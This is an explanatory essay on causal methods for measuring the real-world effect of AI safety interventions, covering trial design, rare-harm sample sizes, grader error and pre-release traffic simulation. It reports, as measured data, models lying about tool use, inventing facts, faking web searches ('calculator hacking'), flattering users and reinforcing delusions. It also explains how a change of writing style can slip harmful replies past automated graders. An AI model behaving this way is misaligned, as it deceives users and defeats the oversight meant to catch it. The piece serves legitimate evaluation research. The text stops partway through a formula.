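# Measuring the real-world effect of AI safety interventions with causal methods

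## Why a safety intervention's effect is hard to measure

A safety intervention is a measure that a company adds to a deployed AI product to reduce harm. The company may retrain the model, filter its output, show a crisis line's number to users in distress, set an age limit or ban an account. The intervention's effect is the difference between the harm people suffer with it and the harm they would have suffered without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so investigators have to estimate it. The methods for doing so, called causal inference, come mostly from medicine, economics and the experiments that internet companies run on their own products.

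AI companies usually publish a different comparison, between the model's answers before and after a change. For example, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the updated model fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted 65 to 80% less often than before in conversations about severe mental illness, suicide and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

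Such conversations are a tiny part of ChatGPT's traffic. OpenAI estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on more than 800 million weekly users, the technology newsletter Platformer calculated in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* that the first group contains 560,000 people and the other two 1.2 million each. Some people fall into more than one group, so adding the counts would overstate the total.

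OpenAI based its claim on estimates from live traffic and backed it with clinicians' ratings and automated scores on difficult test conversations.

| Subject of the conversation | Fall in undesired responses, live traffic | Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings | Desired responses on the difficult test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27%, then 92% |
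| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50%, then 97% |

The columns measure different things. For live traffic and the difficult test, OpenAI compared the update with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025. The clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. The test conversations came from cases that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. On psychosis and mania, failures fell by 89% on the test (from 73% to 8%), 65% in live traffic and 39% by the clinicians' count. So even the size of the change in the model's answers depends on which conversations, judge and older model one picks. The clinicians also disagreed with each other about whether a response was desirable. Two of them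 agreed 71 to 77% of the time, while two people tossing coins would agree half the time.

Still, there is good evidence that the answers improved, and some of it comes from outside the company. In August 2026 the evaluation group Transluce published more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and 157 invented users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o and others of its generation. But the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that some protections had got worse. It was based on more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026.

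OpenAI did not report whether fewer people came to harm. Its figures don't cover suicide attempts, hospital admissions or calls to crisis lines. At the time, Platformer hoped for data within a year on whether the harms had become less common. OpenAI's next detailed results, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), were again rates of safe responses on difficult tests, which rose by 16 to 52%. In September, *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a public benchmark, which also scores responses. The gap extends beyond OpenAI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, lists the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses as a key challenge for policymakers.

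### From a response to a harm

Between a retrained model and a person who is better off lies a causal chain with four links:

1. The intervention changes the model's response.
2. The response changes what the user does.
3. What the user does changes the harm to that user or to somebody else.
4. The harms add up across society, including among people who never touched the product.

A message that refers a suicidal user to a crisis line works only if the model shows it, the user calls, the call helps, and the user doesn't move the conversation to a chatbot that shows no such message. Platformer points out that users can easily ignore a hotline message. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Platformer that the company was exploring whether a button would get more people to make contact than a number they have to dial. Scoring the model's response cannot answer that question,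 because the answer depends on what users do. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise criticizes tests of factual errors for leaving out whether users notice an error and correct it, or trust it and pass it on.

Let *u* be the share of conversations with an undesired response, *p* the risk that a user comes to harm after an undesired response, and *q* the risk for the same user after a desired one. The overall rate of harm is *up* + (1 − *u*)*q*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update cuts *u* from 10% to 3.5%, a fall of 65%, and that *p* is 2 in 1,000 and *q* is 1 in 1,000. Harms per million conversations then fall from 1,100 to 1,035, about 6%. They would fall by the full 65% if *q* were zero, and not at all if *p* and *q* were equal. OpenAI's figures concern *u*, but the benefit depends just as much on the gap between *p* and *q*. That gap probably varies from person to person.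 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that emotional dependence may magnify the consequences of an unsafe response, because people are more influenced by advice from a trusted confidant.

Methods differ in how far they can trace an intervention's effects. Running old conversations through a new model measures only the change in its responses. A trial with real users can also track what people do next and, if it lasts long enough, how they fare. Comparisons between whole groups or regions can detect harm to bystanders, but they usually provide less evidence about why that harm changed.

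### What an effect is

ChatGPT reminds users to take breaks during long sessions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show whether the reminder worked, because people who have been chatting for a long time are often about to stop anyway. The reminder did very little if users would have stopped within those five minutes in 45% of these conversations without it, but it worked very well if they would have stopped in only 10%.

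Statisticians describe the problem in terms of two potential outcomes for each user: *Y*(1), what happens if she gets the intervention, and *Y*(0), what happens if she does not. The effect on her is the difference, *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Because she either gets the intervention or doesn't, we can observe only one of these outcomes, however well we document her case. For example, Platformer reports on a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after asking ChatGPT for help. Chat logs can show what the model answered, but not what would have happened if it had answered differently.

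Average effects are easier to estimate. The average treatment effect is the mean of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) over a population, or the mean difference in an outcome between everyone getting the intervention and no one getting it. Researchers still have to specify the estimand, which is the exact quantity they want to learn, including the outcome, the population, the period and the alternative used for comparison. "The effect of the October update" is too vague. A precise estimand would be the difference in the share of adult users who attempt suicide within 90 days if all of them get the October model rather than the August model. The alternative needs particular care in OpenAI's case, because the company had also widened access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models and added the break reminders. Its 65% figure for suicide and self-harm covers the rollout of "additional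 safeguards and the improved model", so it doesn't isolate the effect of the retraining.

A before-and-after comparison uses last month's users to estimate how this month's users would have fared without the intervention. This works if nothing else important has changed. Confounding occurs when something else affects the outcome and also differs between those with and without the intervention, so the comparison mixes its effect with the intervention's. ChatGPT's growth could easily confound such a comparison. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) and more than a billion by September. New users may differ from earlier ones, and OpenAI warns that its estimates of how common distress is may shift as its users' behaviour changes.

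An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. A chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are in distress. Over the next year, a million more people join, none of them in distress, and the company introduces a safety intervention that raises the risk for distressed users from 1% to 1.2% and does nothing for the rest.

| | Distressed users harmed | Other users harmed | All users harmed |
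|---|---|---|---|
| Last year, no intervention | 1,000 of 100,000 | 900 of 900,000 | 1,900 of 1,000,000 (0.19%) |
| This year, with the intervention | 1,200 of 100,000 | 1,900 of 1,900,000 | 3,100 of 2,000,000 (0.155%) |
| This year, if no one had got it | 1,000 of 100,000 | 1,900 of 1,900,000 | 2,900 of 2,000,000 (0.145%) |

The company never sees the bottom row. It sees the rate of harm fall from 0.19% to 0.155%, or by about 18%, and could reasonably conclude that the intervention worked. But the intervention harmed 200 people, and the whole improvement came from the newcomers. If the company knew which users were in distress, it could compare similar users, but it can't observe much of what affects people before they use its chatbot. Researchers studying AI companions have the same problem, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls for study designs that better separate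 the effects of chatbot use from users' earlier social and psychological circumstances.

Randomisation deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the intervention. Suppose the company splits this year's two million users in half at random. Each half will contain about 50,000 people in distress, and the halves will be alike, on average, even in characteristics the company did not think to measure. Growth and news events will also affect both halves equally, because the comparison covers the same year. If the counts come out as expected, 1,550 people come to harm in the half with the intervention and 1,450 in the other. The difference, 100 more per million, estimates the average treatment effect and has the right sign.

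The estimate is also uncertain, since a different random assignment would have given somewhat different counts. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that if the trial were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true effect. Here the interval runs from 7 fewer people harmed per million to 207 more. Because that range includes zero, a trial with two million users is not enough to rule out that the intervention has no effect, even though it really does harm people.

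Companies already run many randomised experiments called A/B tests, in which they give randomly selected groups of users different versions of a product and compare the results. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that OpenAI ran A/B tests on versions of a GPT-4o update in April 2025. One version won because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too flattering, but management released it anyway, and OpenAI withdrew it after a public backlash. The test may well have correctly estimated the version's effect on return visits, but its effect on harm was a different estimand.

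### Rarity, delay and spillover

Serious harms are rare, much rarer than the conversations that might precede them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) draws a parallel with early drug approvals, when regulators took the absence of bad reactions in small trials as evidence of safety, and thalidomide was among the failures that followed. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 conversations, a test with 520 prompts will find nothing wrong about 95% of the time. When harm is rare, even a detector that is almost always right can flag more healthy people than people in danger. Harms can also go unmeasured because nobody is looking for them. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs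 of self-harm or distress, so that period provides no baseline for those signs.

Many harms also develop slowly. Dependence on a chatbot, or withdrawal from friends, may build up over months, and there is still little long-term evidence on adolescents. Early measurements can even suggest the opposite of the long-term effect. In a statement about the GPT-4o episode quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Investigators can wait for the late outcome or use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that takes its place. Waiting is difficult because models change quickly. OpenAI's August and October models were seven weeks apart, so by the time a study has followed users for a year, the company will often have replaced the model being studied.

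Finally, the effects spill over to other people and products. The victim of a scam or a fake intimate image may never have used the product that produced it, so the product's conversation logs will not contain what happened to her. Bengio and colleagues find that such harms are well documented but that data on their prevalence and severity are limited. Someone banned by one company may also open a new account, go to a competitor or download an open-weight model, whose safeguards are easier to remove. The company then records less misuse while the number of victims stays the same. Spillovers also distort the comparison between users with and without the intervention. If a user with the intervention passes on what she learnt to a friend without it, the friend's outcome no longer measures what happens without the intervention. Statisticians call this interference. A user then has a potential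 outcome for every way of handing out the intervention among the people who affect her, instead of only two.

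## Counting rare harms: sample size and labelling errors

The invented trial above covered two million users and still could not rule out that a harmful intervention had no effect. Investigators can foresee such a result by calculating how many users a trial needs. To do this, they have to guess the rate of harm with and without the intervention and choose how often they will accept being wrong. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none and aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is as large as they guessed.

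### How many users a trial needs

The standard formula gives *n*, the number of users in each arm of the trial (those with the intervention or those without it):

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ is the rate of harm without the intervention and *p*₂ is the rate with it. *z*₁ is 1.96 for the 5% threshold and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, so the first factor is about 7.85. The term in square brackets measures the chance variation in the outcomes. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many users.

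Trials of common events need modest sample sizes. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*, a study of older patients leaving hospital, used a one-sided version of the formula and needed 229 patients per group to detect a fall from 30% to 20%. If a hypothetical harm affects 14 in 100,000 users a year and an intervention prevents a tenth of cases, the rates differ by only 1.4 in 100,000, and the trial needs 10.7 million users per arm for a year. If the intervention reaches only a tenth of the people at risk, the overall reduction is 1% and the required sample size rises about a hundredfold.

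| Users in the analysis | Yearly risk without the intervention | Cut in risk | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if the intervention reaches all those at risk | 14 in 100,000 | 10% | 10.7 million |
| Everyone, if it reaches a tenth of those at risk | 14 in 100,000 | 1% | 1.1 billion |
| Only users with a warning flag | 1,000 in 100,000 | 10% | 148,000 |

To detect a 10% cut in a rare harm, a trial needs nearly 1,500 people who come to harm in the arm without the intervention, whether they come from 10.7 million users at low risk or 148,000 at high risk. Investigators therefore sometimes count related events together. *A community intervention trial of multimodal suicide prevention program in Japan* compared whole regions, and its planners assumed a suicide rate of 20 or 30 per 100,000 and a reduction of 15 to 20% over three years. They also expected half as many ambulance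 transports for self-harm as suicides, so counting both would increase the number of events by half. By the formula above, detecting a 20% fall from 30 suicides per 100,000 takes about 1.2 million person-years per arm, before allowing for similarities between people in the same region.

The flag in the last row of the table reduces the required sample less than it seems to, because the company has to find the flagged users first. Suppose 0.14% of users are flagged, which is close to OpenAI's estimate of the share who show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If their yearly risk is 1%, they account for a tenth of all the harm. The company then has to screen about 106 million users per arm to find 148,000 flagged ones. That is still about a tenth of the 1.1 billion needed without the flag, because the analysis leaves out the other nine tenths of the harm, which the intervention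 could not have prevented and which only adds noise. However, the estimand is narrower, since the trial now measures the effect on flagged users and misses any benefit or harm to unflagged ones.

The company also has to set the flag before the intervention starts, using the same rule in both arms. In a hypothetical trial, 10,000 users in the old model's arm are flagged for revealing suicidal thoughts, and 100 of them come to harm. The new model's arm has the same numbers, but because the new model asks more gently, another 5,000 users with milder distress also reveal suicidal thoughts, and 10 of them come to harm. The rate of harm among flagged users is 1% with the old model and 0.73% with the new one, an apparent improvement of 27%, even though the new model prevented no harm. To avoid this, the company can flag users based on conversations from before the trial, or give everyone the same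 model until they are flagged and randomise them at that moment.

### What a clean test rules out

Many safety tests find no failures. If a fraction *p* of conversations go wrong and a tester draws *n* of them at random, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability is 5%, since any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

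The test mentioned earlier, which found no failures in 520 prompts, is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.58%, or about one conversation in 170. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, a tester needs 30,000 conversations without a failure. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

The rule assumes that the prompts are a random sample of real use, which test prompts rarely are, and that the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices only a fraction *s* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*sn*), which is five times as high when *s* is 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI graders that check automated transaction agents, uses roughly that figure for the share of failures such a grader catches. It concludes that without independent human labels *s* is unknown, so a reported failure rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate.

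### Errors in the grader

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so companies rely on graders, usually AI models, to label each one as showing or not showing an undesired behaviour. A grader's sensitivity is the share of undesired responses that it flags. Its specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it leaves alone. If *p* is now the true rate of undesired responses, the grader will report a rate *q* that mixes correct flags with false ones:

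*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives a correction:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI graders.

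Suppose 0.15% of responses are undesired and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million conversations it produces these counts:

| | Undesired responses | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | about 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 300 | about 997,500 |

Only about 55% of the flags are right, and the reported rate is 0.22% instead of 0.15%. A company can make its grader flag more cautiously, but then it will miss more real cases. OpenAI describes this trade-off in its monitoring and accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

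The correction recovers 0.15% if the company knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. In practice it has to estimate both from conversations that people have labelled, and for rare harms nearly all the difficulty comes from estimating the specificity. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), who measure violations on the image-sharing site Pinterest, point out in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Lee and colleagues' variance formula adds up the uncertainty from the reported rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. In the example above, even if people label 10,000 acceptable responses to estimate the specificity, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.07% to 0.23%.

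Human labels are also imperfect, as the disagreements among OpenAI's clinicians showed. Ordinary conversations are surely easier to judge than the difficult ones the clinicians rated, but the estimate of specificity has to be accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and even rare disagreements could make it too inaccurate.

### When a new model changes the grader's errors

A safety trial compares two rates, so labelling errors distort the result less if their rates are the same in both arms. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so it has the right sign but is too small. The percentage fall can be understated much more, because false flags remain when real cases become rarer. If the true rate in the example fell by two thirds, from 0.15% to 0.05%, the measured rate would fall by only 36%, from 0.22% to 0.14%.

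A safety intervention, however, often changes how the model writes, and the grader may judge the new style less accurately. Suppose the new model produces as many undesired responses as the old one but words them more warmly, and the grader's sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%. The grader now catches 900 of the 1,500 undesired responses per million instead of 1,200. If there are few false flags, the measured rate falls by a quarter although nothing has improved. In the example, the thousand false flags reduce the fall to 14%. But if the company corrects for false flags and still assumes a sensitivity of 80%, its estimate falls by the full quarter, from 0.15% to 0.11%.

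A loss of this size is plausible. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses in different styles, which barely changed whether people labelled them harmful. A widely used grader from the HarmBench safety benchmark missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten to read like a story. A second grader's miss rate rose from 50% to 70%, while a third's hardly changed. The test used only 100 responses, half of them harmful, and graders from 2024, so the exact figures mean little for current products. But the results show that a harmless-looking change of style can alter a grader's sensitivity by 20 percentage points or more.

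A grader can have this problem even when its overall accuracy score is good. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists, then pressed them in different ways to say that these existed. The automatic grader that labelled the answers had a high overall score (an F1 of 0.916, where 1 is perfect), but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the follow-up prompt. Based on the grader's labels, one kind of pressure raised the rate of false assertions by 9.3 percentage points. When a second AI model labelled the same answers, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The samples were too small to establish that the false-positive rates differed between prompts, and no human checked the second model's labels. Two other comparisons in the study kept their direction.

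Crayton also gives a formula for the error in a comparison. In each arm, the grader adds false positives and loses missed cases, so its net error is

*b* = (false-positive rate) × (1 − *p*) − (miss rate) × *p*

and the measured difference between the arms is off by the difference between their values of *b*. The company thus needs to know the grader's errors separately for each model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen otherwise. He compared two language models on multiple-choice biology questions, where he knew the right answers. Google's Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The raw labels of an AI grader put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero by a wide margin.

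Lee and colleagues claim that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when undesired responses are more common in one set of conversations than in another. Fiedler's result limits this advantage. The claim holds as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but changing the model can change them.

The same doubt applies to OpenAI's figure of 65% fewer undesired responses. The company had trained the updated model to answer with more empathy and to point people towards real-world support, so its style had probably changed too. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the grader's error rates separately for the old and new models. Grading errors could account for part of the fall or hide a larger one. They are unlikely to account for all of it, because the clinicians, whose ratings don't depend on the automated grader, also saw an improvement.

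### Getting more from human labels

One remedy is to have people label a random sample of each model's conversations and use it to adjust the grader's results. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out how to do this with valid confidence intervals. The estimate is the average of the grader's labels over all *N* conversations, minus the average difference between grader and human in the *n* conversations that people have labelled. If the grader flags too many conversations, the sample shows by how much, and the subtraction removes the excess. The 95% interval is

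estimate ± 1.96 × √(*V*₁/*n* + *V*₂/*N*)

where *V*₁ is the variance of the difference between grader and human, and *V*₂ the variance of the grader's labels. The method makes no assumptions about how accurate the grader is. It does require the labelled sample to come from the same kind of conversations as the rest, which means fresh labels for every new model.

It gains surprisingly little for rare harms. Almost all of the 10,000 conversations in a random sample will be harmless, and people and the grader will agree about them, so the result depends on the few informative cases. The table applies several methods to the grader above, assuming it has labelled a very large number of conversations.

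| How the company uses 10,000 human labels | 95% interval around a true rate of 0.15% |
|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels only | ± 0.076 points |
| Random sample, prediction-powered inference | ± 0.071 points |
| The same, with the best possible weight on the grader | ± 0.057 points |
| 1,000 labels on flagged and 9,000 on unflagged conversations | ± 0.036 points |

The last row uses stratified sampling. The company divides the conversations into groups, samples the more informative group more heavily and then weights each group by its true size. Dobi and colleagues use a finer version every day at Pinterest. An image's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and they weight each sampled image to correct for the uneven selection. Every image has some chance of selection, so a bad risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. A language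 model then labels the sample, and people check part of its work. The resulting rates correlate only weakly with users' confirmed reports, which suggests that counting complaints can't replace sampling.

Stratified sampling does little to help count the cases a grader misses, because they are scattered among nearly a million unflagged conversations. In the example, people who label 9,000 of these should expect to find about three undesired responses, each representing 111 conversations. If a new model lowered the grader's sensitivity to 60%, they should expect to find about five. The estimate would be right on average, but counts this small vary too much by chance to reliably distinguish the two cases. Labelling more conversations would help, but more people would have to read private conversations.

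Companies can also reduce chance variation with data from before the experiment. Suppose a trial measures how many hours people spend with a chatbot. Most people who used it heavily last month will do so again this month, so analysts can subtract the part of each user's hours that last month's hours predict. This reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the two months' hours. With a correlation of 0.7, the trial needs about half as many users. Rare harms are much harder to predict. Even if all of the harm fell on the 1.4% of users with known warning signs, and their yearly risk was 1%, adjusting for those signs would reduce the required number of users by only about 1%. This is because 99% of the people with warning signs would come to no harm.

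### Finding harm in health records

Even perfect labels would describe only conversations, so investigators need records from outside the product to find out whether people come to harm. A large American suicide-prevention trial used health records for this. It tested online messages to people with suicidal thoughts, similar to what AI companies now offer, although it did not involve AI.

*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes the design. The participating health systems routinely gave outpatients a depression questionnaire that asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Each week a computer program searched the records for adults who had reported such thoughts on more than half the days, and immediately assigned them at random to one of three groups. The first group continued with their usual care, and the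 investigators did not contact them. The second group got messages from a care manager, who assessed their risk and helped arrange treatment. The third group was invited to an online course, supported by a coach who sent reminders, that taught four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, an established treatment for people at risk of suicide. For the next 18 months the investigators looked for self-harm in the health systems' records, insurance claims and death certificates.

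Patients could decline the help, but the investigators randomised them without asking first, because a trial limited to willing participants would not show what happens when a health system offers it to everyone. For the same reason, they estimated the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not each person took part. They planned for 6,500 patients per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting a 25% reduction from a risk of 3.8%. A 25% reduction was the smallest benefit that would have persuaded the health systems to adopt the programmes. By the formula above, detecting a 10% reduction with 80% power would take about 38,000 patients per arm.

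*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports the results for 18,644 patients with follow-up data, out of 18,882 randomised in four health systems. Within 18 months 540 people harmed themselves, 45 of them fatally. Of the 540, 162 were in the usual care group, 172 had been offered care management and 206 had been offered the online course. Offering the course raised the rate of self-harm by an estimated 29%, with a 97.5% confidence interval from 2% to 64%. (The investigators used 97.5% because they were making two comparisons.) For care management the estimate was a 7% increase, with an interval from a 16% reduction to a 37% increase.

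The evidence that the course did harm is moderate. The interval only just excludes zero, and when the investigators counted only severe self-harm, or used a broader definition, the intervals included zero. But the trial ruled out the possibility that either programme achieved the 25% reduction the health systems had hoped for. Gregory Simon and his colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News (2022), concluded that these low-intensity versions did not improve on usual care, especially when offered to such a broad group, but they did not regard the results as an argument against systematic prevention. A clinician grading the course's content would probably have approved of it, since it taught skills from a treatment with good evidence behind it, and the possible harm appeared only in the count of self-harm.

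Health records also contain labelling errors. An outreach programme may bring patients into contact with clinicians, who then record injuries that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Severe self-harm is less likely to go unrecorded, so its estimated increase of 34% is evidence against more complete recording as the explanation, although the interval was wide.

An AI company that wanted to repeat this design would first have to identify its users, and an email address is rarely enough to find someone's hospital records. The health systems already held their patients' records, and they enrolled only people they also insured, so that they would see claims from other hospitals. An AI company would have to work with insurers or with countries that keep national health registers. It could send its users' identities and trial groups to an independent research body, which would match them with the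 records and return only the totals for each group.

Consent would be harder. Ethics committees let Simon and colleagues randomise patients without consent because the programmes seemed to add minimal risk and the comparison group got the care it would have received anyway. The health systems had also told their members that researchers might use their records. Chatbot users have no such arrangement with their hospitals, so the company would probably have to ask for their consent. It would have to ask before randomisation so that users' assigned group could not affect their answer. If one in ten agreed, the company would have to approach nearly 3 million flagged users to fill two arms of 148,000, and the people who agreed might differ from those who refused.

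The results would also arrive slowly. Simon and colleagues expected records of suicide attempts to take three months or more to reach them. They enrolled their first patients in March 2015 and published in February 2022. A chatbot company might replace its model dozens of times in seven years, so record linkage is better suited to testing lasting safeguards, such as a crisis referral, than a particular model version. Someone would also have to monitor for harm during the study. In the suicide-prevention trial, a statistician compared the groups three times a year and reported to an independent board, while the other investigators remained unaware of the results. Nobody tried to judge the cases individually because, according to the protocol, several hundred suicide attempts were expected and reviewing any single one could not have shown whether the trial had caused it.

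## Testing a new model on real conversations

Before releasing a retrained model, a company can test how it would have responded in past user conversations. Users never see the new responses, so the test puts nobody at risk. It measures the intervention's effect on the model's responses, which is the first link in the causal chain.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The method has five steps:

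1. Draw user messages at random from the recent traffic of the model now in use. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Use an AI grader to measure how often each known misbehaviour occurs, and record these rates as a forecast.
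5. After the release, apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic and compare.

### What the comparison estimates

Investigators can normally observe only one of a user's two potential outcomes, but they can observe both potential replies by having two models answer the same conversation prefix. Because the user and everything said so far are identical, any systematic difference between the replies must come from the change of model, provided both models run in the same software environment.

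Let *r*(5.4 → 5.2) be the share of undesired replies when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. The estimand is

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) − *r*(5.2 → 5.2)

or the average effect of switching models on the next reply, in the conversations people had with GPT-5.2. It describes replies rather than people, so someone who sends 100 messages counts 100 times as much as someone who sends one. Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone who mentions suicidal thoughts only in a temporary chat never enters the sample.

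The change in real traffic after a release is a different quantity, because the conversations change as well as the model. Williams and colleagues found that, in the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Some of that variation came from other adjustments OpenAI made during that time. These shifts would confound a simple before-and-after comparison.

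### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect. For GPT-5.4 they registered forecasts before the release. After the release they improved their software and registered new forecasts, which were the main ones, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

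The simulation predicted the direction of large changes well. It was right in 12 of the 13 cases where a kind of harmful content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts was right in 7. Three of its six misses were ties, because no model produced any extremist content on the difficult prompts. The simulation got these three right, but by small margins. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, which in a sample of about 200,000 means two flagged replies instead of one. Excluding extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 cases right and the difficult prompts got 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got 8 right and the difficult prompts 9, about as many as guessing would.

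Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of behaviour and model. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's real rates.

A formal test gave a similar result. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change, but overall it was not (*p* = 0.66). It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was also closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but this comparison favours the simulation, since it includes only behaviours for which a forecast of no change was wrong. Nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change this much. The simulation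 predicted rates better than the difficult prompts did (*p* = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they had corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts.

| Undesired replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real traffic | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
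| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation clearly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. It did not predict the rise in emotional reliance, which became 2.5 times as common and was one of the problems OpenAI had tried to reduce by retraining ChatGPT in 2025. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which happened 21 times as often as forecast. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

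Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that searching for unknown misbehaviour works. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before that model's release. But this is a single success, shown in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own traffic after the release. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

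real rate / forecast = [real rate / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4 → 5.2)]

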